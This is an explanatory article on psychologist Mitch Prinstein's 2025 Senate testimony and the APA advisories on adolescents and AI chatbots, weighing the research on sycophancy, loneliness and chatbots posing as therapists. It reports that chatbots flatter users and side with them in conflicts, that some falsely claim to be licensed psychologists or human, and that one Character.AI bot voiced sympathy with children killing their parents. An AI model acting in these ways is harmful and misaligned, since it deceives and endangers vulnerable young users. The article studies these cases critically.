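# Mitch Prinstein and the American Psychological Association on adolescents and AI chatbots

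## Who Mitch Prinstein is, the Senate hearing and the APA's 2025 advisory

Mitch Prinstein is an American psychologist who studies how children and teenagers get along with their peers. On 16 September 2025 he testified about AI chatbots before a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the American Psychological Association (APA), the country's largest scientific and professional organisation for psychology. He argued that chatbots built to agree with their users exploit a stage of brain development in which young people crave approval, that time spent with them takes away from the human contact through which teenagers learn to deal with other people, and that chatbots posing as therapists mislead people in distress. Three months earlier the APA had published a health advisory on AI and adolescents, in which an expert panel summarises research and makes recommendations without legal force. Prinstein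 presented his main points to the senators as conclusions of that advisory, which is only partly accurate.

### Career and posts

Prinstein came to chatbots from research on friendship and popularity. His written testimony for the hearing, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), draws on two reviews of peer-relations research that he co-wrote and on *Popular* (2018), his book for general readers. He reports from this work that teenagers who do well with their peers tend to be healthier and more successful decades later, so a machine that might stand in for a friend falls within his field.

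In February 2023, as the APA's chief science officer, Prinstein told the full Senate Judiciary Committee about the dangers of social media for young people. By September 2025 he was the APA's chief of psychology. The official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists him as "chief of psychology strategy and integration". He spoke for an organisation of more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates.

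He appears to have since left that post. *AI and children's mental health*, an undated appeal for signatures to an open letter to Congress, lists him as "outgoing Chief of Psychology for the APA". In February 2026 the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) introduced him only as a professor of psychology and neuroscience at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), but this is weak evidence that he had left, because the same sentence named the university as a partner. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), published in November, also places him at UNC, with its Winston Center on Technology and Brain Development. The change came after the hearing, but the month is uncertain. His 2025 testimony was the APA's official position, whereas in his autumn 2026 statements he speaks for himself and a new group he helped to set up.

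That group is the AI Psychological Research Coalition, a US non-profit founded by the psychologist Zak Stein. According to SmarterArticles, Stein and Prinstein began discussing it in September 2025, the month of the hearing, with the Human Change Foundation and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, which criticises the technology industry. In February 2026, Fairplay announced the launch of the coalition, then called the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition. The founders wanted to document emerging risks, inform product design and public policy, and help clinicians recognise and treat conditions related to AI use. They also began collecting anonymous accounts from adults who had seen someone's behaviour or mood change after long use of a chatbot.

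The coalition held its first conference at UNC on 19 and 20 October 2026. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended. The speakers included the former US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy and the sociologist Sherry Turkle, and Prinstein used the occasion to publicise a survey of middle schoolers' chatbot use. By the end, as SmarterArticles relates, the participants had agreed on seven areas that urgently need research:

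- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- cognitive functioning, including learning
- social functioning, including attachment
- emotion regulation and identity
- overreliance and "addictive-like" use
- how people come by their information and beliefs
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

The coalition's own literature review fairly describes the group as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Several of its founding partners campaign for legislation. The headline of its post-conference release, the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), refers to addressing "AI's Psychological Harms", so the agenda assumes that the harms exist. The coalition is therefore not a neutral scientific body, though that doesn't make the research it sponsors wrong.

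### The hearing

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held the hearing. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired the subcommittee, and Richard Durbin of Illinois was its senior Democrat. Three parents testified before Prinstein did. A Texas mother, identified as Jane Doe, said that her teenage son had become paranoid and begun to harm himself after months on the app Character.AI, although she had set screen-time limits and parental controls. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide at 14 after a long involvement with chatbots on the same app. Matthew Raine's son Adam had died by suicide at 16, after what his father described as months of encouragement from ChatGPT. Doe and Garcia were suing the company behind Character.AI, and the Raines had sued over ChatGPT.

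The fourth witness was Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families. His organisation had tested chatbots using accounts registered to fictional 14-year-olds. He said Meta's assistant gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide. Hawley said he had invited the companies and had asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to come or send someone. Nobody came, so the Senate Judiciary Committee heard no witness who would defend the products or who doubted the research on harm. This is a reason to check Prinstein's claims against other evidence.

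The parents were describing two kinds of product. Character.AI offers companion chatbots, characters with whom a user has a continuing relationship as friend, partner or confidant. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, made for tasks from homework to programming. In practice the two can overlap. Raine's family had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool, and he told the senators that it went from homework helper to confidant. The APA also came to treat the types as overlapping. In November 2025 it issued a separate document on mental health, the *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*. According to The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, the advisory counts companions as a kind of general-purpose chatbot. It puts only wellness apps in a separate category, because they offer help with stress or mood but make no medical claims and so are not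 regulated as treatment.

Prinstein spoke last, and made five points in his opening statement:

1. AI chatbots built into toys could disrupt the development of infants and toddlers, who need close ties with human adults to acquire language and learn to regulate stress.
2. Adolescents are no less vulnerable, because chatbots that flatter them and agree with them appeal to a brain that is unusually sensitive to social feedback, and take away practice with real people.
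3. Companies can use what young people tell a chatbot, including details about their health, almost as they please, so Congress should make privacy the default for minors and forbid the sale of their data.
4. People are using AI to make deepfakes, fabricated but realistic images or recordings of real persons, and especially sexual ones of women and children, against which the law should protect a person's likeness.
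5. Chatbots are presenting themselves as licensed psychologists, which Congress should prohibit.

Prinstein's written testimony devotes several pages to toys. He reports that almost half of young children use AI voice assistants daily, and asks what happens to a toddler's attachment to a talking bear when the subscription runs out. He adds that few toymakers have worked out what a toy should do if a child confides that an adult is hurting them. He also told the senators that any young person who has ever put a photo online is at risk from deepfakes.

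### The June 2025 advisory

The APA published *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* in June 2025. Its panel included Dorothy Espelage of UNC, Jacqueline Nesi of Brown University and Linda Charmaraman of the Wellesley Centers for Women. Espelage and Charmaraman had also worked on the APA's earlier advice about social media. Experience with social media shaped the new document, in which the panel urged everyone concerned to consider young people's safety early this time.

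The American Psychological Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025) covers both "generative" AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, and "interactive" AI, which holds conversations, forms relationships or tailors recommendations. It defines adolescence as ages 10 to 25. The APA's advisory panel called age "not a foolproof marker for maturity or psychological competence", according to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel* (2025). Kaminske explains in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, a summary for the education site Learning Scientists, that advice suited to a 16-year-old may not suit a 12-year-old, and that adolescents of the same age will respond differently to the same content because they differ in maturity, temperament and neurodiversity. A single cut-off at 18, when people legally stop being minors, would fit the panel's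 view badly because it would treat all minors alike and leave out 18- to 25-year-olds, whom the panel counts as adolescents.

The panel made ten recommendations. Nesi, a panel member, explains them in *What should we do about kids and AI?*, giving her own opinions. Kaminske gives most of the detail on who should do what.

1. **Healthy boundaries with simulated relationships.** Developers should remind young users regularly that they are talking to a bot, and should encourage human contact. Policymakers should write rules that protect adolescents' mental and emotional health. Parents and educators should explain that AI output can be wrong and that some bots serve purposes other than the user's.
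2. **Different AI for adults and adolescents.** Developers should give young users age-appropriate default settings, less persuasive design, human oversight, clear explanations and rigorous testing.
3. **Uses that help development.** Students should question what AI produces and let it supplement their existing ways of learning, with educators guiding them.
4. **Less harmful content.** Developers should keep dangerous, illegal, biased or age-inappropriate material away from adolescents, offer ways to report it, and work with psychologists and educators.
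5. **Accurate health information.** Developers should ensure accuracy or warn repeatedly of errors, state that AI does not replace professional advice, and direct users to a counsellor, paediatrician or other suitable adult. Parents and educators should repeat the warning.
6. **Data privacy.** Developers should be open about what they collect, give users control, and limit the use of adolescents' data for advertising or sale. The panel extends this to biometric and neural data, which can give insight into mental states.
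7. **Protection of young people's likenesses.** Platforms should restrict the use of adolescents' images and voices. Parents and educators should talk about the risks of posting pictures, and schools should consider policies on hateful AI-generated material.
8. **Support for parents.** Companies, policymakers, educators and health professionals should together produce usable guidance, and developers should build parental controls that people can understand.
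9. **AI literacy.** Educators should teach it within core subjects, policymakers should draw up state and national guidelines, and developers should explain their algorithms and data practices in accessible terms.
10. **Research.** The panel wants studies that follow young people over time and can separate cause from correlation, with diverse participants and open data. That task falls to scientists and funders, and also to the companies, which hold the usage records.

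Developers have the largest share of the responsibilities on this list. Teenagers themselves appear mainly in the third recommendation, which is also where the panel is most favourable to AI. It accepts that AI can help students brainstorm, organise, summarise and synthesise, and can give them personal feedback. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the panel citing research that these functions make key concepts easier to understand and retain. Kaminske is more doubtful. She points out that deciding what to write down is one of the first steps in learning from a lecture, and that a student who has AI summarise the notes skips it. She still supports the recommendation because it leaves teachers and students to weigh the drawbacks for themselves.

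### How the testimony differs from the advisory

The advisory is milder than Prinstein's Senate testimony. Kaminske describes its outlook as neither "all good" nor "all bad", and WCW's *Talking to AI*, from Charmaraman's own institution, uses the words "nuanced and complex". Prinstein sounded much the same when the advisory came out. He told Chatterjee (2025) that AI "can really be a great way to help start a project", before turning to false information and relationships with bots. But in September he described the platforms as "data mining traps". His written testimony acknowledges AI's "immense potential" in healthcare, but in its pages on adolescence he doesn't mention the learning benefits that the panel had listed.

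The widest gap concerns the advisory's "central message", which Prinstein says is that AI systems designed for adults are "fundamentally inappropriate for youth" and require safeguards informed by developmental science. The advisory does call for safeguards. But the claim that adult systems are fundamentally inappropriate appears neither in Kaminske's and Nesi's accounts of the ten recommendations nor in the passages that Gallagher quotes. The closest match is the second recommendation, headed "AI for adults should differ from AI for adolescents". Someone can agree with that and still let a 15-year-old use an ordinary chatbot to plan an essay, which is roughly what the third recommendation encourages. Prinstein's sentence is best read as his own, stronger interpretation, which treats one of the ten recommendations as the message of the whole advisory.

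Some of Prinstein's five oral points match the advisory more closely than others. Data privacy and the misuse of likenesses correspond to the sixth and seventh recommendations, although the panel mostly asked companies to restrain themselves, while Prinstein asked Congress to legislate. Adolescents' vulnerability to chatbot relationships underlies the first recommendation, where the panel wrote that young people may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding, and that bots may displace real relationships. Prinstein's remarks about lifelong illness and early death draw on the peer-relations research instead. For chatbots posing as psychologists, the panel asked for disclaimers and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Prinstein's demand for a ban relates more to the APA's separate complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. None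 of the ten recommendations covers AI toys, which is unsurprising in a document about people aged 10 to 25. In his written testimony, Prinstein bases his point about toys on a meeting of experts organised by Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital.

He also told the senators that the advisory identified areas where "regulation is needed immediately", but the APA had said that parents, young people and educators could act on some recommendations at once, while others would need larger changes from platforms and policymakers. Some of the shift is to be expected from a witness who had five minutes to persuade legislators and was seated beside parents who had lost their children. The concerns come mostly from the panel, but the certainty and the insistence that Congress act first are largely Prinstein's, and are based on developmental research that he brought to the hearing himself.

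## Why Prinstein thinks agreeable chatbots harm adolescent development

Prinstein's argument starts with the timing of brain development. In his written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he explains that the regions beneath the cortex that make people crave attention and approval mature rapidly when puberty begins. The prefrontal cortex, which controls impulses and weighs risks, does not finish maturing until the mid-20s. He calls this gap a neurodevelopmental mismatch and says it leaves adolescents with "all gas pedal and weak brakes".

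A chatbot that praises its users, agrees with them and is always available gives teenagers the approval they crave, so they keep talking to it. Prinstein argues that this takes away time they could spend practicing with other people. Friends are less agreeable than chatbots, and teenagers learn empathy, compromise and resilience by getting through small quarrels and misunderstandings with them. Those who miss out will have worse relationships later with colleagues, partners and their own children.

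Prinstein thinks the harm then becomes a cycle in which teenagers who are bad at friendship retreat to the "safety" of a bot, don't get better at it, face more rejection and retreat again.

An imaginary 14-year-old, Ella, jokes about her friend Ruth in a group chat. Ruth is hurt and stops replying. Ella asks a chatbot whether Ruth is overreacting, and it tells her that the joke was harmless and her frustration is understandable. She feels better and doesn't apologise. If she had phoned Ruth, she would have had an awkward ten minutes and found out how the joke sounded to someone else. On Monday Ruth sits with other people, and that evening Ella goes back to the chatbot, which is as friendly as before. By her next quarrel, Ella has fewer friends and has had less practice than her classmates at making up.

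The story assumes that the chatbot takes Ella's side, though it could have suggested that she ring Ruth. It also assumes that the time she spends with it replaces time with friends rather than time watching videos alone, and that her relief makes her less willing to repair the friendship, though it might have calmed her down enough to try.

Prinstein also considers chatbots harder to supervise than social media. Teenagers know when they are on a social media app, and most parents use similar ones, but many parents have never tried the chatbots their children talk to. Some bots also pretend to be human, and he gives the example of one that breaks off a conversation by saying its parents are calling it to dinner.

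### The brain's response to approval

Prinstein cites *The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (2016), by Lauren Sherman and colleagues, as evidence that the brain's reward regions mature early. Sherman's team scanned the brains of 32 teenagers aged 13 to 18 while they looked at photos in a feed resembling Instagram. The researchers had set the number of "likes" on each photo. The teenagers liked a photo more often if it already seemed popular. When their own photos appeared with many likes, they showed more activity in several brain regions, including the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system.

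This is decent evidence that teenagers find approval from their peers rewarding. But the experiment included no adults, so it can't show that teenagers find it more rewarding than adults do. In a later study of 61 people aged 13 to 21, Sherman's team found that the response of the nucleus accumbens grew with age among high-school students but not among college students. That suggests a gradual rise through the teens more than a surge at puberty. Neither experiment involved a chatbot. The teenagers believed the likes came from other young people, and whether praise from a machine has the same effect on them is an open question.

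Other researchers dispute the mismatch model as a guide to how teenagers behave. Kathryn Mills and colleagues (2014), in *The Developmental Mismatch in Structural Brain Maturation during Adolescence*, used repeated scans of 33 people to trace their brain growth from childhood to adulthood. In most of them, at least one of two regions involved in emotion and reward matured before the prefrontal cortex. But among the 24 who also described their teenage behaviour, the researchers found no link between this mismatch and risk-taking or thrill-seeking. With so few people, they could easily have missed a modest link.

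In *Beyond Stereotypes of Adolescent Risk Taking*, Daniel Romer, Valerie Reyna and Theodore Satterthwaite (2017) object more broadly that much teenage sensation-seeking is a healthy way of exploring an unfamiliar world, and that harmful impulsiveness is typical of only some young people. If they are right, Prinstein's "weak brakes" describe a vulnerable minority better than a whole age group. But they are criticizing a theory of risk-taking, and Prinstein's argument needs only the weaker claim that approval matters a great deal to teenagers, which few people would deny even without evidence from brain scans.

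### What agreement does to people

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. Prinstein cites *Social Sycophancy* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, when he writes that relationships with chatbots can be obsequious, deceptive and "disproportionally powerful for teens". The paper supports the claim that they can be obsequious well. Cheng's team compared eight language models with human advisers, measuring how much each protected the self-image of the person asking, for example by validating their feelings or accepting their account of a problem without question. On open-ended requests for advice, the models did this 47% more than the humans. The team also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models approved of the behaviour in 42% of the cases where the forum had judged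 the poster to be in the wrong.

The researchers measured what models write and did not test teenagers, so the paper is not evidence that sycophancy affects teenagers disproportionately.

Cheng and a partly different team did test the effect on people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, posted a few weeks after the hearing. It reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that did not simply side with them. Those who got the sycophantic model were afterward more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use that model again.

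This is the best support for the scene between Ella and Ruth, and it is stronger than anything Prinstein had in September 2025. It shows that agreement can make people less willing to make up after a quarrel, and that people like the product that has this effect. But the participants were adults, and the researchers measured intentions after a short exchange. They did not test whether a teenager who has hundreds of such exchanges ends up worse at handling conflict. Prinstein's source for the claim that minor conflict builds social skills is a 2014 handbook chapter on how people learn to resolve conflicts, published eight years before ChatGPT.

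### Time with friends

Prinstein says that every hour with a chatbot is an hour without human practice. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that chatbots displace human contact, because the hour might otherwise have gone to television or homework. Showing displacement would require evidence that people see less of each other because of chatbots.

The best such evidence is an experiment published in November 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. During the two weeks, the 14-day group met more people in person and spent more time socialising than the one-day group. They also became less lonely relative to the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed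 using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). The effects on loneliness look modest, and the first is not far below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Still, because participants were assigned at random, the result is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of the trial's participants, which is awkward for Prinstein's argument. When they had to go without AI, they asked other people for the kind of help it would normally have given them, and that brought them into contact with others. AI may therefore displace human contact for reasons that have little to do with flattery or companionship. A teenager who stops asking a classmate to explain the maths homework may lose some human contact even if the chatbot is blunt. This widens the concern about displacement, but making chatbots less sycophantic would do little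 to fix it. The trial was also not designed around adolescents, whose school days put them among their peers whether or not they use AI.

Surveys don't suggest that chatbots have replaced friends for most teenagers. MPR News' *Youth mental health expert* (2025) reported that about 70% of American teenagers had used AI companions by 2025, a figure from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, for which Michael Robb and Supreet Mann surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. Prinstein cites the study in his testimony, but leaves out that 80% of the teenagers who used companions spent more time with real friends than with the bots. Only 6% said the reverse. Some 39% had used social skills in real life that they had first practised with a companion, which is the opposite of what he predicts. But about a third had taken something important or serious to a companion instead of a person. These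 answers are self-reported, and teenagers may be poor judges of whether their social skills are improving.

Prinstein has since surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state, and he discussed the results with NPR's Rhitu Chatterjee in October 2026, according to SmarterArticles. More than half of the pupils were already using chatbots. Roughly two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with a human peer, which would be 8% to 16% of a class of 25. Prinstein added that the children were using chatbots for reasons they would not share with their parents or teachers.

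The survey shows that a minority of children like the idea of replacing a peer with a machine, but not that they have done so or that they felt differently before chatbots existed. A shy 12-year-old might have given the same answer about books or video games. But the retreat cycle is most plausible for these children, and a few in every class add up to a large number.

Prinstein writes that teenagers who do well with their peers have less anxiety, depression and substance abuse over the next forty years, as well as higher salaries and longer lives. In one large study of this kind, Ylva Almquist (2009) followed more than 14,000 Stockholm children who had been asked at about age 13 which classmates they liked working with. The children whom few classmates chose had higher rates of several serious illnesses over the next three decades.

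But these studies measure how well other children accept a child, and nobody randomly assigns children to be popular. Poverty, temperament or early illness could lead both to rejection at school and to bad health later, and researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. Even if acceptance does cause the later benefits, it doesn't follow that a few hours a week with a chatbot would make a child less accepted. The studies suggest that losing acceptance could do serious harm, but they don't measure how much chatbots affect acceptance.

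### How many children use companions

Prinstein says that companion apps account for "over 40% of the AI apps children use". The figure comes from *Generative AI App Use among US Youth*, by Anne Maheux of UNC and colleagues, which was an unpublished manuscript when he cited it. Co-author Scott Kollins is an executive at Aura, which sells software for monitoring children's devices. If the data come from families who use such software, they may not represent children in general.

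The 40% figure is the share of apps that are companions, not the share of children who use one. Because there are many small companion apps and only one ChatGPT, companions could make up 40% of the apps counted even if most children spent nearly all their time on ChatGPT.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a Common Sense Media finding that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. By 13, the minimum age on most popular chatbots, nearly three-quarters had. In his testimony a year earlier, Prinstein said that between 10% and 20% of children under 13 used generative AI. The figures come from different methods, so the increase is probably not quite as steep as it looks, but he was right that use was spreading quickly and that age limits were not keeping younger children out.

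### Loneliness and the direction of cause

Prinstein told the senators in writing that cross-sectional research "consistently" links adolescents' use of AI for companionship with loneliness and worse mental health. His only citation for this is another unpublished manuscript by Maheux and colleagues, and it is about young adults, who count as adolescents only under the APA's wide definition.

Later surveys have found a similar association with poor mental health. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, collected data from more than 5,500 students between October 2025 and April 2026, in schools and districts enrolled in its programme. According to NPR, students who turned to AI when they were in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts. Nearly two-thirds of the students used chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or when they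 felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Yet most of the companion users whom Robb and Mann surveyed still spent more time with real friends than with their AI companions.

Surveys like these can't show whether the chatbots made anyone lonely or distressed. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed research, said that AI use might be contributing to poor mental health or that students already in distress might be more likely to turn to AI. *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben* (Horváth, 2026), an article on a Hungarian site about children's screen use, describes a study of nearly 40,000 Canadian students. More than a fifth had asked AI for emotional support or advice, and clinical-level emotional difficulties were twice as common among those who had. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers accounted for loneliness and other background factors. They suspect that children who are already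 struggling seek out the chatbots.

This objection is less damaging to Prinstein's argument than it first appears. His cycle begins with a teenager who already struggles with friends, so he too expects lonely teenagers to seek out chatbots. For there to be a cycle, though, the chatbot must also leave them lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

Some experiments find that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, at least for a while. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot relieved adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Prinstein acknowledged such research in his testimony but replied that using companions makes loneliness worse over longer periods. There is now some support for that. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*,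 an article on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later, as the retreat cycle predicts. Maheux told NPR that preliminary data on young people also suggest effects in both directions.

The studies that found relief don't contradict those that found later loneliness, since something can comfort a person tonight and still leave them with fewer friends next year. But a longitudinal study shows only which change came first, not whether it caused the other. A teenager whose parents are divorcing might start using a companion chatbot in March and be lonelier by June because of the divorce.

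SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford, which found that the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially those with few people to talk to. The article interprets this as a reversal of the usual effect of confiding. But unhappy people have more to confide, and people without friends have no one else to confide in, so the same pattern would appear even if the chatbots had no effect on well-being.

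Struggling teenagers do not use chatbots only to retreat. In a survey of more than 24,000 students in England, only 2.7% had used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those students were also getting help elsewhere (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*).

### Whether young people trust AI more than adults

In his testimony, Prinstein states in bold type that children and adolescents are more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults, and more likely to trust what AI tells them than what their parents and teachers tell them. If this were true, it would make every other part of his argument more worrying, because the chatbot's bad advice would outweigh everyone else's good advice. He attributes the claim to "emerging research" and cites a longitudinal study of adolescents' social media use and mental health, and recommendations to parents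 and early-childhood educators from a volume on learning in the first eight years of life. Neither is about whether teenagers trust chatbots more than their parents, and it is hard to see how either could support such a specific comparison.

The survey by Robb and Mann, which Prinstein cites elsewhere, makes his claim about trust look unlikely for most teenagers. Half of the teenagers said they did not trust information or advice from AI companions, and only 23% trusted it quite a bit or completely. That share was somewhat higher among those aged 13 and 14 (27%) than among those aged 15 to 17 (20%). The survey doesn't refute his claim outright, because Robb and Mann did not ask teenagers to rank chatbots against their parents.

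The claim about confiding is more plausible. A third of companion users in that survey had chosen a bot over a person for a serious conversation, and the middle-school pupils told Prinstein's team about chatbot uses they hid from adults. People can confide in a chatbot without trusting its advice much, just as they can confide in a diary.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier by adapting the experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran. With parents' consent, they would recruit teenagers who already use chatbots for company, so that the study didn't introduce anyone to a product that might harm them. They would randomly assign some to carry on as before, some to use the same chatbot made less sycophantic, and some to stop for several months with access to human support. They would need to record how much time the teenagers spent with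 friends, how they handled real quarrels and how lonely they felt, and they should ask classmates as well as the teenagers themselves.

If teenagers handled quarrels better after using the less sycophantic chatbot, that would support Prinstein's belief that agreement does the damage. If only those who stopped using chatbots saw more of their friends, the hours spent on chatbots would matter more than the flattery. If stopping made the loneliest teenagers lonelier, he would be wrong about the children he worries about most. Two weeks would be too short to test the cycle he describes, because friendships take longer than that to fail and social skills take longer to fall behind.

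## Chatbots that present themselves as therapists

Each US state decides which professional titles only licence-holders may use. In his written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Prinstein explained that most states protect "psychologist", and often "psychiatrist", "social worker" and "licensed professional counselor" too, but most let anyone use "therapist", "psychotherapist" and "therapy". In those states, title laws don't stop a company from offering teenagers a "therapist" with no training. Few teenagers know which of these words imply a licence, and Prinstein thinks many adults don't either.

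The gap is narrower in some states. The *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), filed against Character.AI for two families, states that Texas also restricts the titles "psychotherapist" and "counselor" and forbids anyone to practise psychotherapy without a licence, whatever they call themselves. But legislators wrote these laws with human practitioners in mind, and it is unclear whether software can "practise" anything, or whether the company or the user who created a character would be responsible if it did.

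Some chatbots use the protected titles anyway, so protecting the word "therapist" as well would not have stopped them. For 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, a reporter asked a user-made character on Instagram whether it was a licensed therapist, and it replied that it was a licensed psychologist. Other characters there gave made-up licence numbers.

### The Character.AI "psychologist"

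Prinstein's main example was a Character.AI character that presented itself as a psychologist and had taken part in "millions of chats". He also described a reply in which a Character.AI chatbot seemed to validate a user's violent thoughts about his parents. He cited an NPR story for both claims. The story, republished as MPR News' *Lawsuit* (2024), supports the second claim better than the first.

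NPR reported that users had made millions of bots, but it didn't say how many chats the psychologist bot had. Other reporting makes Prinstein's number plausible. According to The Decoder, a character called "Psychologist" received 78 million messages in a year, and the site had 475 similar bots. One chat can contain dozens of messages, so the number of chats would be much lower, but it could still be in the millions. Sam Zaia, a New Zealander, made the character for his own use.

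The violent reply comes from the Texas lawsuit brought by the mother who testified as Jane Doe. By NPR's account, her 17-year-old son had complained to a bot only about limits on his screen time. It answered that it was sometimes unsurprised by news of children killing their parents after years of abuse, and that it had no hope for his parents. This is worse than the validation of violence Prinstein described, because the bot introduced the violence itself.

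But the Texas complaint does not attribute this violent reply to a psychologist character. The boy did talk to one, and the lawyers quote it separately. It told him that his parents had almost robbed him of his childhood and asked whether he felt it was too late to get those experiences back. Prinstein never says outright that the psychologist character produced the violent reply, but a reader of his testimony would probably assume so. The character's actual reply is less shocking but may better illustrate Prinstein's concern, because a competent therapist would have asked what the parents were worried about.

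Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit, but told reporters it had a separate model for teenagers and a disclaimer in every chat that characters are not real people. It had added a further warning to characters with names like "psychologist" or "doctor", telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. The company also said more than 80% of its users were adults, according to a New York Times article carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025).

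The characters contradicted the disclaimers. In *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, Harrison Dupré describes a popular "therapist" bot that claimed to have a Harvard degree and a licence, and insisted it was human. The Texas lawyers report a similar test in which someone registered as a 13-year-old. The app recommended a "Mental Health Helper", which said it was a real person and not a bot. The lawyers had an interest in finding such answers, but Harrison Dupré independently got much the same result.

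In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Law360 reported in January 2026 that the company and Google had agreed to settle the Texas case and several others. A court is therefore unlikely to decide in these cases whether a chatbot can practise psychotherapy without a licence.

### The APA's request to the Federal Trade Commission

In December 2024, nine months before the hearing, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asking it to investigate chatbots that claimed to be mental health professionals. His letter named Character.AI. He repeated the request to an FTC panel in February 2025, saying that a human therapist who gave some of the bots' answers could have lost their licence. Prinstein told the senators that the APA had also approached the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

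This was a sensible way around the title laws, because the FTC only has to show that a claim misleads consumers, whether or not a state protects the words in it. In the same month as Evans's presentation, the agency penalised DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and barred it from repeating the claim. A case against Character.AI would be harder, since the company can point to its disclaimers and argue that it deceived nobody. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the families, replies that a small notice cannot outweigh a conversation that contradicts it.

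The FTC declined to comment on Evans's presentation. In June 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups filed its own complaint about therapy bots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The complaint was addressed to the FTC and to attorneys general and licensing boards in every state (Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies*, 2025). In August, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into the marketing of chatbots as mental health tools.

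On 11 September 2025, five days before Prinstein testified, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The APA had wanted an inquiry that would compel companies to share internal data, and this one did. But it was a study rather than an enforcement action, and it focused more on companionship than on false credentials. It is unclear whether the APA's letter influenced the inquiry.

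### The November 2025 advisory

Prinstein was a staff consultant for the advisory on mental health that the American Psychological Association issued after the hearing. The expert panel separates three kinds of product:

- **General-purpose chatbots**, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, which people use for support although their makers did not design them for it. The panel found little or no evidence behind them.
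- **Wellness apps that use AI**, which address stress or emotional well-being. Some have a basis in research, and others disclose little about how they work.
- **Wellness apps without AI**, such as mindfulness programmes and symptom trackers.

Products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved as treatments fall outside the advisory, as do tools for clinicians.

The panel first recommends against relying on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy. Therapists are trained to challenge patients as well as support them, but many chatbots are sycophantic and could reinforce delusions or, in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, a compulsive need for reassurance. A chatbot that works mainly from text also misses tone of voice and facial expression, and the panel considers it unpredictable in a crisis. Other recommendations cover dependency, privacy, safeguards for children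 and other vulnerable people, AI education and better research.

The panel asks developers to limit a chatbot's memory so that users are less likely to imagine a continuing relationship, and to have outside auditors check mental health products before release. It wants legislators to bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It advises parents to watch for social withdrawal, changes in sleep and talk of an AI friend.

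It does not tell people to stop using AI. Someone already in therapy may use a chatbot as a "supportive adjunct", for instance to rehearse introducing themselves to people. Therapists should ask patients about such use without discouraging them from being honest. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* summarises a separate APA guide, which also accepts using AI to organise one's thoughts or prepare for an appointment.

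This advice is reasonable for people who have a therapist but less useful for those who don't. The panel notes that a chatbot may be the only private outlet some young people have. To address this, it says governments should fund more human care, but that won't help a teenager who needs someone to talk to this month.

### How many young people use chatbots for support

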